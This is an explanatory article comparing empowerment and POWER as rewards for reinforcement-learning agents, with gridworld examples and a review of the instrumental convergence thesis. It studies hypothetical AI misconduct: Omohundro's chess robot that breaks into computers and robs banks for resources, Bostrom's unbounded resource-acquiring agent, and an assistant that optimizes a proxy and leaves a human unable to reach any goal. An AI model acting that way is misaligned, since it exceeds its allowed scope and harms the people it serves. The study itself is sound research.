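# Keeping options open and accumulating resources: two rewards for artificial agents compared

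## Background: agents, rewards and the drive to acquire resources

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward usually comes from a task, such as scoring points in a game. Some researchers instead reward agents for keeping many different futures possible, whatever the task turns out to be. The best-known reward of this kind is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

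Separately, some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI argue that capable agents with almost any goal would have reason to gather matter, energy and money. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Money and energy let their holder do many things, so an agent that maximizes its options might hoard them without end. Whether it would do so depends on what the reward counts and what "hoarding" means.

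### A robot, a coin and a gate

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. A flag stands in the bottom right corner and a coin lies in the top left. The robot picks up the coin when it reaches that cell. On each turn, the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. Researchers call such worlds gridworlds, and like them because a person can work out the best behaviour by hand.

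The five moves are the robot's actions. A state describes the situation, including everything that affects what happens next. Here it must include both the robot's cell and whether the robot has the coin, so the nine cells give up to eighteen states. Transitions are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action. They can involve chance (on a slippery floor, "right" might work only eight times in ten). The reward is a number that the robot receives after every turn, say 1 for reaching the flag, which ends the run, and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and learning is the search for the policy that brings the most reward.

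"The most" needs a definition, since rewards arrive at different times. In the standard one, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out, the agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each turn of delay. Walking straight to the flag takes two moves and earns 0.9, because the count of steps begins at zero. Going by way of the coin takes six moves and earns $0.9^5$, about 0.59. The best policy ignores the coin.

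If a gate around the flag opens only in exchange for a coin, walking straight to the flag earns nothing. The best policy is then to fetch the coin, carry it to the gate and use it to reach the flag, for a total of 0.59. The reward is unchanged and does not include the coin, but the coin is now instrumentally valuable, meaning that it is worth having as a means to the flag, which is the final goal.

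Suppose instead that the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every turn that ends with the coin in hand. This is a stock reward, one that rises with the amount of a resource the agent holds, regardless of what that resource makes possible. Keeping the coin forever earns $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$. Carrying it straight to the gate collects four rewards, worth about 3.10 after discounting, or 3.69 if the designer also keeps the flag's reward. Both totals are below 9, so the robot keeps the coin and the gate stays shut.

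### External and intrinsic rewards

The flag's reward is extrinsic, meaning that somebody who knows the task wrote it for that task. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's relation to its environment, not on an external task. Aubret and colleagues compare two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. They also cite a stricter condition from developmental robotics, that an intrinsic reward must not rely on any prior assumption about what the agent's observations mean.

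On the nine-cell floor, an intrinsic reward might be the number of cells the robot could occupy after one more turn. That number is three in a corner and five in the centre, so a robot with this reward heads for the centre. The designer does not have to say that flags are good, which is much of the practical appeal, because many tasks give rewards so rarely that a learner cannot tell whether it is improving. Aubret and colleagues give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must carry out a long series of particular actions before receiving any reward.

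A stock reward is external under this distinction, even though it may look like a general-purpose motive, because someone has to decide which items count, such as coins but not pebbles.

### Why almost any goal favours acquiring resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the first full statement of the argument about resources in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings the following year. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. All computation and physical action, he reasoned, use space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*).

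Omohundro's recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals of getting both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It benefits from getting these resources early because it then has longer to use them and can keep others from getting them first. Nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts against theft. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that more resources help with almost all goals and that the system has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them.

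Omohundro also expects such systems to have a drive towards efficiency, which discussions of the acquisition drive often leave out. They would try to use every joule and every atom effectively for their goals, and would divide resources among their parts so that an extra unit would do equal good in each. The chess robot would therefore seek more resources, but it would use its computing power for chess instead of hoarding it.

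In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a thesis. He held that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The situation mattered on the nine-cell floor, where the coin was indispensable with the gate and worthless for the same goal without it. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

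Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might keep acquiring resources well beyond a modest level, even with no social rivals to impress. First, mature technology would let it turn basic matter and energy into nearly anything, including faster computation, backup copies and defences, and such projects could use far more than one planet's resources. Second, acquiring more would take much less effort once it could build a self-replicating space probe, because after one successful launch the probe's copies could continue the expansion. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could then use distant matter to compute better plans for that planet, or to guard it.

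Discounting does not obviously stop this expansion, even for an agent that values the far future at almost nothing, because, as Bostrom noted, it shrinks the value of the resources a future probe uses as well as those it brings back. Suppose a probe launched at time $T$ uses resources worth $c$ and brings back resources worth $b$ after $k$ further steps. Its value today is $\gamma^T(\gamma^k b - c)$, whose sign does not depend on $T$. If launching is worthwhile now, it will also be worthwhile in a hundred million years, provided $b$ and $c$ stay the same.

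In his most striking example, an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues as long as checking adds some certainty and sacrifices nothing the agent cares about.

The thesis depends largely on that proviso, as Bostrom acknowledged. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or easily turn them into something useful, may often find it not worth investing in more. The same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power, since a latecomer may find everything taken. He added that strategic considerations among several powerful agents were not well understood and might qualify the thesis significantly. The thesis predicts that an agent will serve the instrumental value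 somehow, but not which actions it will take. His case for *unlimited* acquisition is therefore strongest for a single, unopposed, technologically mature agent, and much weaker for others.

Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, gives a sharper condition. A goal implies using every available joule if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Making paperclips meets this condition, at least as the goal is usually described. A goal that an agent can fully achieve with bounded effort, combined with a penalty on side effects, does not. Showing that an agent would acquire a resource also requires comparing that plan with the alternatives, not just with doing nothing. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but it is a poor plan if another seller offers the same ticket for $400.

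### What counts as a resource

These writers use "resource" loosely. Omohundro's list includes time, which cannot be stored. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which an agent holds a pool of resources and allocates them to different regions of its universe. The allocation determines which actions the agent can take in each region, and those actions consume or produce resources. The model is deliberately broad enough to count technology as a resource, even though using a technique, such as one for smelting iron, does not use it up.

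For the question of hoarding a narrower definition works better. A resource, here, is something with four properties:

- An agent can store it and carry it over from one moment to the next.
- Using it uses it up, at least for the holder. A battery runs down, and a coin passes into the gate.
- It converts into many different outcomes. Money and energy do this well, and a key that fits one lock hardly at all.
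- While one agent holds a unit, others cannot use that unit.

Matter, energy and money count as resources. Knowledge does not, because using it does not deplete it and two agents can have the same piece of it. A good position, such as the centre of the nine-cell floor, is not a resource either, because it gives the robot more choices but nothing to save or spend. The distinction matters because an agent can gain options from knowledge and position as well as from resources.

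Resources vary in how easily they can be converted into other things, and money is of little use where there is nothing to buy. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal study of power-seeking, finds some support for the claim that agents will acquire all-purpose resources such as money, energy or compute, but concedes that assuming these help with any goal requires considerable idealization.

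### Money in the first empowerment papers

Money was part of the case for empowerment from the beginning. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire looked for a single measure that could guide any organism or robot, instead of a goal designed by hand for each. They started from quantities that already serve as goals in particular cases: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. More sugar gives the bacterium more time and so more places it can reach, higher status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and "more money means more opportunities and more options". They also cited the board game Othello, where play improved once people recognized the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

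In a second paper from the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned the observation into advice. They wrote that someone who does not know what to do would do well to choose actions that lead to higher status and to more power, money and control. Their slogan for the empowerment measure itself was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Later work makes the same association. The 2019 survey by Aubret and colleagues explains empowerment by noting that a person with many resources can do more than a poor one. Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, an essay on freedom-seeking machines, goes further, saying that "wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom".

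The Hertfordshire argument uses the bank balance as an example of a measure that is too specific, so these passages do not mean that an empowered agent is a rich one. Rewarding an agent for its balance would be a stock reward, and the three authors proposed empowerment to replace such goals with what they took to be the reason behind them. Their experiments also contain no money or anything else that an agent could save and use up. The agents move through open grids and mazes, push a box, or evolve new sensors and actuators.

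Both literatures reason that resources widen the range of things an agent can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares base their argument on this step, writing that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk from AI, gives conditions under which the step is valid. Suppose an agent can choose among a set of policies $\Pi_1$, and a resource enlarges the set to $\Pi_2$ while every old policy stays available with the same value and no added penalty. Then the best policy in $\Pi_2$ is at least as good as the best in $\Pi_1$. This is nearly a truism. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response from others, and any of these can violate the conditions. The best policies in the two sets may also be equally good, so the result does not show that an additional resource helps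 at all.

Money brings options, so an agent whose final goal is to have options seems to have a direct reason to hoard it. But options may not require money, and the thousandth coin may not bring as many as the first.

### Three questions about hoarding

Calling an agent a hoarder can mean that it acquires resources, that it acquires them without limit, or that it refuses to spend them. People who store water before crossing a desert acquire a resource, but they stop when they have enough and drink it on the way. Bostrom's paperclip agent acquires resources without limit but spends them freely on repeatedly checking its work. An heir who has no earnings and leaves an inheritance untouched refuses to spend but acquires nothing more. Evidence of one of these behaviors is therefore not evidence of the others.

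On the nine-cell floor, acquiring resources means fetching the coin. When its goal is the flag, the robot fetches the coin if the gate is there and not otherwise.

*Does the robot acquire resources without limit?* Suppose a larger floor has a hundred coins and a single gate. Arbital's condition about the extra joule applies here too, with options in place of paperclips. The robot has reason to keep collecting after the first coin only if each further coin adds enough to what its reward measures to outweigh the effort of walking to it.

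A reward for the stock of resources pushes an agent towards refusing to spend them, except on investments that return more than they use up. Arbital makes the related point that a paperclip maximizer needs no separate term in its goal for the resources it holds, and that such a term could interfere by leading it to hoard materials instead of making paperclips from them. It is harder to predict whether a reward for options would make an agent refuse to spend, because when the robot pays a coin at the gate, it loses whatever else the coin could have bought but gains whatever lies on the other side.

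## Empowerment: how much of the future an agent can control

Whether a robot gains or loses options by paying its coin to pass through a gate depends on how its designer counts options. Empowerment is one way to count them. It treats the world as a communication channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is what the agent observes some steps later. Empowerment is high if, in the best case, that later observation reveals a lot about which actions led to it.

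### From entropy to empowerment

Information theory measures "a lot" in bits. It begins with entropy, which is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone has seen it. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for somebody who knows $X$. Subtracting it gives the mutual information, the amount that $X$ tells an observer about $Y$:

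$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Let $X$ be an agent's actions and $Y$ its later observation. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ as a combination of variety and controllability. The first term is large when many different outcomes can occur, and the second is small when the actions determine which one does. A slot machine has many possible outcomes, but the player can't control which one occurs. Knowing exactly how the player pulled the lever makes the outcome no less uncertain, so the two terms cancel and the mutual information is zero.

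Mutual information also depends on habit. An agent that always takes the same action conveys nothing by it, even if it could have done a hundred other things. Channel capacity removes this dependence by assuming that the sender uses its signals in the most informative proportions:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Capacity is therefore a fact about the channel alone, meaning the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ with which each input produces each output. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions through the world and back to its own sensors. For an agent in state $s$ that takes $n$ actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and then observes $O_n$, the $n$-step empowerment is

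$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n \mid s)$$

The number $n$ is the horizon. In one example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent has a hundred different actions but can't tell their results apart, so its empowerment is zero. In another, an agent can reliably bring about either of two states that it can tell apart, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

The formula treats the actions as a sequence because some effects depend on a combination of actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. A display shows 0 until the end, when it shows 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. If the agent chooses at random, knowing only one choice doesn't help an observer predict the next display, so adding up the information step by step gives zero, while the two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

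### When empowerment is a count, and what noise does to it

In a deterministic world each sequence of actions leads to exactly one observation. Nothing remains uncertain to somebody who knows the actions, so $H(O_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n) = 0$ and only the variety term is left. Variety is greatest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, and the agent can always mix its action sequences so as to make them so. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, derive the result:

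$$E_n(s) = \log_2 (\text{number of distinguishable states reachable in } n \text{ steps})$$

On the nine-cell floor, a robot that observes only its position has a one-step empowerment of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits in a corner and $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits in the centre. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit.

Empowerment guides behaviour only when the agent's reach and its senses are both limited. With a horizon of four steps, the robot can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits and the centre no longer scores highest. Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. The scores are also equal everywhere if the sensors record every past action, because each sequence of actions then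 produces a different reading wherever the agent starts.

Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the results of different actions overlap. Suppose one lever lights a red lamp and another lights a green lamp. If both always work, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If each lights the wrong lamp 20% of the time, empowerment drops to 0.28 bits, although the agent can still bring about both colours. If each lights the wrong lamp half the time, empowerment is zero because the choice of lever no longer affects which lamp lights.

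A state with a few reliable outcomes can therefore score higher than one with a larger number of unreliable outcomes. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares two such states. In the first, the agent can bring about either of two outcomes for certain. In the second, there are three outcomes, and each action produces its intended outcome with probability 23/30 and otherwise produces one of the other two. The first state has a capacity of 1 bit, and the second has a capacity of about 0.57 bits.

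Ji and colleagues add that the state with three outcomes is still the better place to wait for an unknown task. If each outcome later receives a random value and the agent then picks its best action, it earns about 0.95 on average there, against 0.80 in the state with two sure outcomes. This ranking depends on the convention that the variance of the random values grows with the number of outcomes, so that splitting one outcome into two identical halves changes nothing. If the variance is the same in both cases, the state with two sure outcomes is slightly better, averaging 0.56 against 0.55.

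When outcomes are noisy, simple counting no longer gives the capacity, so researchers compute it numerically, usually with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts by making all action sequences equally likely. It then scores each sequence by how far its outcomes differ from the average mix of outcomes, shifts probability towards the more distinctive sequences, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This gives both the capacity and the mix of action sequences that achieves it. The method becomes impractical when there are too many sequences. Five actions over five steps already make 3,125 sequences, and each further step multiplies that by five. Larger worlds therefore need learned estimates.

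### The box world

An experiment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* shows what empowerment measures. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an infinite square grid, where it can step in four directions or stay put, and let it observe its own position. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. Five steps give 61 cells, so the five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits in every cell. They then added a box that fills one cell, and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could perceive it.

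| Five-step empowerment | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent perceives the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |
| Agent does not perceive the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

An agent standing directly to the left of a fixed box loses three of the 61 cells it could otherwise reach. The box fills one, and the agent can no longer reach the two at the far end of the row behind the box in time, because walking round it takes two extra steps. That leaves 58 cells, or 5.86 bits. Being able to perceive the box makes no difference, since the box never moves and its position gives the agent no new information.

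If the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, each outcome is a combination of the agent's position and the box's. The agent on the left of the box, for example, can stay put for five turns, or it can step right, step back and wait. It ends in the same cell either way, but the second sequence moves the box one cell to the right. From this starting cell the agent can reach 179 combinations, or 7.48 bits. The box has not moved in 58 of them, and the agent has pushed it in the other 121. An agent that starts in the box's own cell can reach the most combinations, 221, or 7.79 bits. On the empty grid, an agent would need ten steps to have that many possible outcomes.

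In the last case, the agent can push the box but cannot perceive it, and empowerment is 5.93 bits in every cell, the same as if there were no box. The agent can still produce the same arrangements of agent and box as an agent that perceives the box. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that the only difference is whether the agent can tell those arrangements apart.

Matter therefore adds to empowerment only where the agent can both change it and observe the change. It must also be close enough to reach, so a box more than five cells away does not affect a five-step score. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) notes that on a uniform grid empowerment grows only logarithmically as the horizon lengthens, and then jumps when a movable object comes within range.

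On the nine-cell floor with the coin, a robot starting in the corner can end in eight different cells after three moves, so its empowerment is 3 bits if it observes only its position. If it also observes whether it has the coin, it can distinguish ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits, because it can end in two of those cells either with the coin or without it. If the robot instead starts in the same corner already holding the coin, and can neither put it down nor spend it at a gate, there are only eight outcomes again. Its empowerment is therefore higher when the coin is unclaimed but within reach than when the robot already has it.

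The designer chooses which observed variables to include when calculating empowerment, and this choice is part of the reward's definition. The formula is the same for every agent, but an agent's preferences depend on which sensors go into it. Salge, Glackin and Polani treat this as a useful control, since a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on moving about can compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone. Whether an empowered agent will gather coins therefore depends partly on whether coins are among the things it observes.

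### Acting blind and acting on feedback

The formula for $E_n(s)$ is *open-loop*, meaning the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results along the way. Real agents usually observe as they act, so in *closed-loop* empowerment each action may depend on what the agent has observed so far.

The difference can be large in a world that involves chance. Suppose a random switch decides which of two buttons lights a red lamp and which lights a green one, and the agent sees the switch only after its first step. If the agent must choose a button in advance, it gets each colour half the time whichever button it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If it can look at the switch before choosing, it can produce either colour, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

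Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out a closed-loop definition that they credit to Philippe Capdepuy. It replaces mutual information with directed information,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_i;\, O_i \mid O_1,\dots,O_{i-1})$$

which at each step counts only what the actions so far reveal about the current observation beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. The restriction is necessary because, with feedback, influence runs both ways. An agent that copies down whatever it sees has actions that match its observations closely, but it is the world that is influencing the agent.

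Closed-loop empowerment over the whole course of events is never lower than open-loop empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains that this is because an agent that may use feedback may also ignore it, and the final state is part of the course of events. In a deterministic world whose starting state the agent knows, the agent learns nothing by looking that it could not have predicted. The box world's numbers would therefore be the same if the agent could look between steps, provided it still counted only final states. Salge, Glackin and Polani hypothesized that feedback would make little difference in most settings, but left the question for future work.

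### Having control and exercising it

Abel and colleagues explain empowerment with two cars. The car with a full tank has more empowerment than the car with an empty tank, even while both are parked, because it can bring about more outcomes. Empowerment in the original sense depends only on the agent's state, its available actions and how the world responds, not on what the agent goes on to do.

Ji and colleagues call this *potential* empowerment and distinguish it from *effective* empowerment, which is measured for a particular set of policies, or skills. The agent picks one of these skills at random and follows it from its current state for a while. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the skill it picked and the state it ends up in. If every skill leads to the same state, effective empowerment is zero, even if other skills could have taken the agent anywhere. Potential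 empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from the agent's current state.

In one illustration, a robot stands on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that seeks potential empowerment makes the robot climb to the top and stay there, because it can take any route down from there. A set of skills with high effective empowerment sends the robot down a different route for each skill. Researchers often call both "empowerment", and most of the large-scale algorithms whose papers cite empowerment train skills. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about agents that exercise control than about agents that seek positions of control.

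Computing empowerment involves finding the most informative mix of actions, but an empowered agent does not behave according to that mix. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the agent works out how it could affect the world without taking any of those actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe the mix as a device for scoring a state. In the centre of the nine-cell floor, the most informative one-step mix is to choose each of the five moves equally often, and a robot that followed it would wander at random. To maximize its empowerment, the robot instead uses the mix only to score each cell, then walks to the centre, which scores highest, and stays there.

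Ji and colleagues use this score, potential empowerment, as the agent's reward at every step and have the agent maximize the discounted total. The reward depends on the agent's current state, so the agent gains nothing extra by using its options unless that leads to a state with a higher score.

### Why capacity has no limit in continuous worlds

Everything so far has involved a finite number of actions and states. Suppose instead that an agent can set a dial to any position between 0 and 1 and then read the position back. If it can tell a thousand positions apart, its empowerment is about 10 bits, and if it can tell a million apart, about 20. Salge, Glackin and Polani show that with perfect precision the capacity of such a channel is infinite. In a computer simulation, the precision of the stored numbers limits the capacity, but the limit is meaningless because almost every action sequence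 ends in a slightly different number, so nearly every state gets the same maximal score.

Noise is part of the cure. If the observation is the action plus random noise of variance $N$, and the average squared size of the action cannot exceed $P$, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

With $P = 15N$ this comes to 2 bits, and with $P = 255N$ to 4 bits. The formula needs both noise and a cap on the size of actions. Without noise the fraction is infinite, and without a cap the agent can overcome any amount of noise with larger actions. Belikov warns that a learning agent would discover this and keep enlarging its actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) is typical of current practice in that it imposes both limits and uses a sensor that selects which components of the state count.

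Dividing the continuous range into bins also makes the capacity finite, but it gives odd results. Salge, Glackin and Polani consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while its designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have two possible outcomes at 1.5 and only one at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. Besides the observed variables, the designer also chooses noise levels and bin widths, and these can change which states the agent prefers.

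The infinity comes from precision and doesn't require a large quantity of anything. Ji and colleagues show this with an agent that can move from its starting state to any of $K$ targets, where it then remains. Its potential empowerment is $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,024 targets it has 9 bits. All the targets can lie inside an arbitrarily small region. If the reward for a later task varies smoothly from place to place, the targets are then all worth nearly the same, and being able to choose among them is worth almost nothing. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees some minimum average gain from choosing a skill after learning the task, provided the possible tasks favour no state over another. The example with $K$ targets shows that this guarantee does not extend to continuous worlds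 with smooth rewards.

### Objects with many settings

A finite world can have the same problem in a milder form. An agent that maximizes its five-step empowerment will walk up to the pushable box and stay close, even though the box serves no purpose, because pushing it increases the number of distinguishable outcomes. Belikov describes an agent that becomes obsessed with a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds predictably, and compares the agent to a person hooked on a computer game.

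Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the preference does harm. A robot assistant decides which of two interfaces will respond to a human over the next three steps. One is a board of seven on-off toggles that affect nothing else. The other lets the human reach any of four goals, one of which is what the human wants. With the board, the human can flip one toggle or none at each step, so there are eight choices per step and 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The useful interface allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, since the human can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none. An assistant that maximizes the human's empowerment will therefore choose the toggles, and the human will be unable to reach any goal. Counting only final states does not change the choice, because the board still gives 6 bits and the useful interface 2.32.

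Seven coins that the human could turn over would add as much to the human's empowerment as seven toggles, because each coin has a visible setting that the human can change. The human would not need to own the coins or have anything to buy with them.

Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone will solve the problem, and suggests changing the world. Each action would cost energy, and when the agent ran low, its movements would become noisy or some of its actions would become unavailable. Its empowerment would then fall even beside its preferred switch, so it would have a reason to leave, recharge and come back. Belikov proposes this as an experiment and reports no results. If it works as he expects, the agent will gather energy without any reward for holding it, because energy keeps its other actions reliable.

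## POWER: how useful a state is for many goals

Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone would want them, so a board of seven idle toggles can outscore four useful goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead scores a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, given a random goal. The paper calls this score POWER and uses it to replace informal arguments about power-seeking with theorems.

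### Averaging over goals

A goal here is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. For each $R$ there is an optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, the discounted total that the agent collects from state $s$ if it follows the best policy for that $R$. POWER averages over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

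The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control it. The fraction converts a discounted total into an average per turn, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state and receives the same reward $r$ every turn. Its total after the first turn is $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves $r$, which averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent instead has a second state to move to and can stay in either for as long as it likes, it will settle in the better one. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so POWER rises to 2/3.

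Suppose the agent can stay in the first state but must return to it immediately after visiting the second. If the second state is better, the agent can occupy it only every other turn. POWER is then $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Empowerment does not distinguish this case from the one where the agent can stay in either state, because it is 1 bit in both at every horizon.

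By the same arithmetic, a patient agent ($\gamma$ close to 1) that can settle in any of $k$ states has a POWER of about $k/(k+1)$. That is 0.91 for ten states, 0.990 for a hundred and 0.999 for a thousand. So even if each coin brings a new option, the hundredth coin adds almost nothing to POWER, and a small penalty for fetching it would stop the agent from collecting it. Rewards are bounded, and Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the average reward of the best state in the world, whereas empowerment has no such ceiling.

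A state's POWER depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only a reward function that rewards being shut down, the shut-down state has the most POWER. Or suppose a patient human must choose permanently between the toggle board and the useful interface. If every arrangement of the seven toggles gets its own random reward, the board's 128 arrangements give the human a POWER of 128/129, while the interface, with its four goals and the option of reaching none, gives 5/6. If only the four goals carry rewards, the board gives 0 and the interface 4/5. POWER therefore avoids the toggle problem only if whoever chooses the distribution already has some idea of what is worth wanting.

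### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment. They first object that someone has to choose a horizon for empowerment, and that this choice can change the result. They give an example of a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows.

An agent in a hub with four rooms around it must leave the hub on one step and return on the next. After nine steps it could be in any of the four rooms, which gives 2 bits. After ten steps it must be back in the hub, which gives 0 bits. The hub therefore scores higher at odd horizons and lower at even ones than a state with two lasting choices, which always scores 1 bit. POWER avoids this alternation because discounting gives weight to every future step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the hub scores 0.66, just below the 0.67 of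 the state with two lasting choices.

Turner and colleagues' second objection is that empowerment ignores the route an agent takes. Suppose that in one building a red door leads only to a red room and a blue door only to a blue room, while in another building either door leads to both rooms. The agent stays in whichever room it enters. In each building it has two possible positions after one step and two from then on, so empowerment is equal at every horizon. But an agent that wants to pass through the red door and finish in the blue room can do so only in the second building, and POWER is higher there. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could handle such cases if it measured the information that actions carry about whole trajectories.

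POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy, which can be unrealistic. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that someone who doesn't know the winning numbers has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses only the policies an agent actually knows. In their example, the agent can reach five end states, but two of them can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has learned how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 with full knowledge. The agent gains options by learning, without acquiring any resources.

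### What the symmetry theorems prove

An example illustrates the central proof. An agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it cannot leave a room once inside. Each room has an upper and a lower state. The agent can stay in either state in the right room, but only in the lower state in the left room.

If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the two rooms, state for state, makes going right the best choice. This is because every course through the left room has a counterpart through the right room, so the agent can now earn on the right whatever it could have earned on the left. Swapping again restores the original, so every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right.

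The converse is false. If the upper states give rewards of 1 and 0.9 and all other states give none, a patient agent goes right whichever room has the 1, because on the left it could collect the reward only every other turn. So going right is better under both reward assignments in some pairs, and going left is never better under both.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" precisely by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its values over the states. "Most" means that, for every such collection of shuffles, at least as many make one action strictly better as make the other strictly better. Suppose the agent can end up in one state on the left or two on the right, and the rewards are 5, 2 and 1. Going right is better in four of the six shuffles, because the 5 lands there. An exact tie would also satisfy the definition, although the theorem rules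 out a tie in every collection when one side has strictly more worthwhile options. As the paper acknowledges, the count gives every shuffle the same weight, however likely a designer would be to write it.

The result requires that the options on one side of a fork contain a copy of those on the other, and that the agent have no other way into either side. A further theorem relaxes the first requirement for agents that maximize average reward per turn and so ignore anything temporary. It compares only the states or cycles in which an agent could end up, and shows that such agents tend to end up in the larger set.

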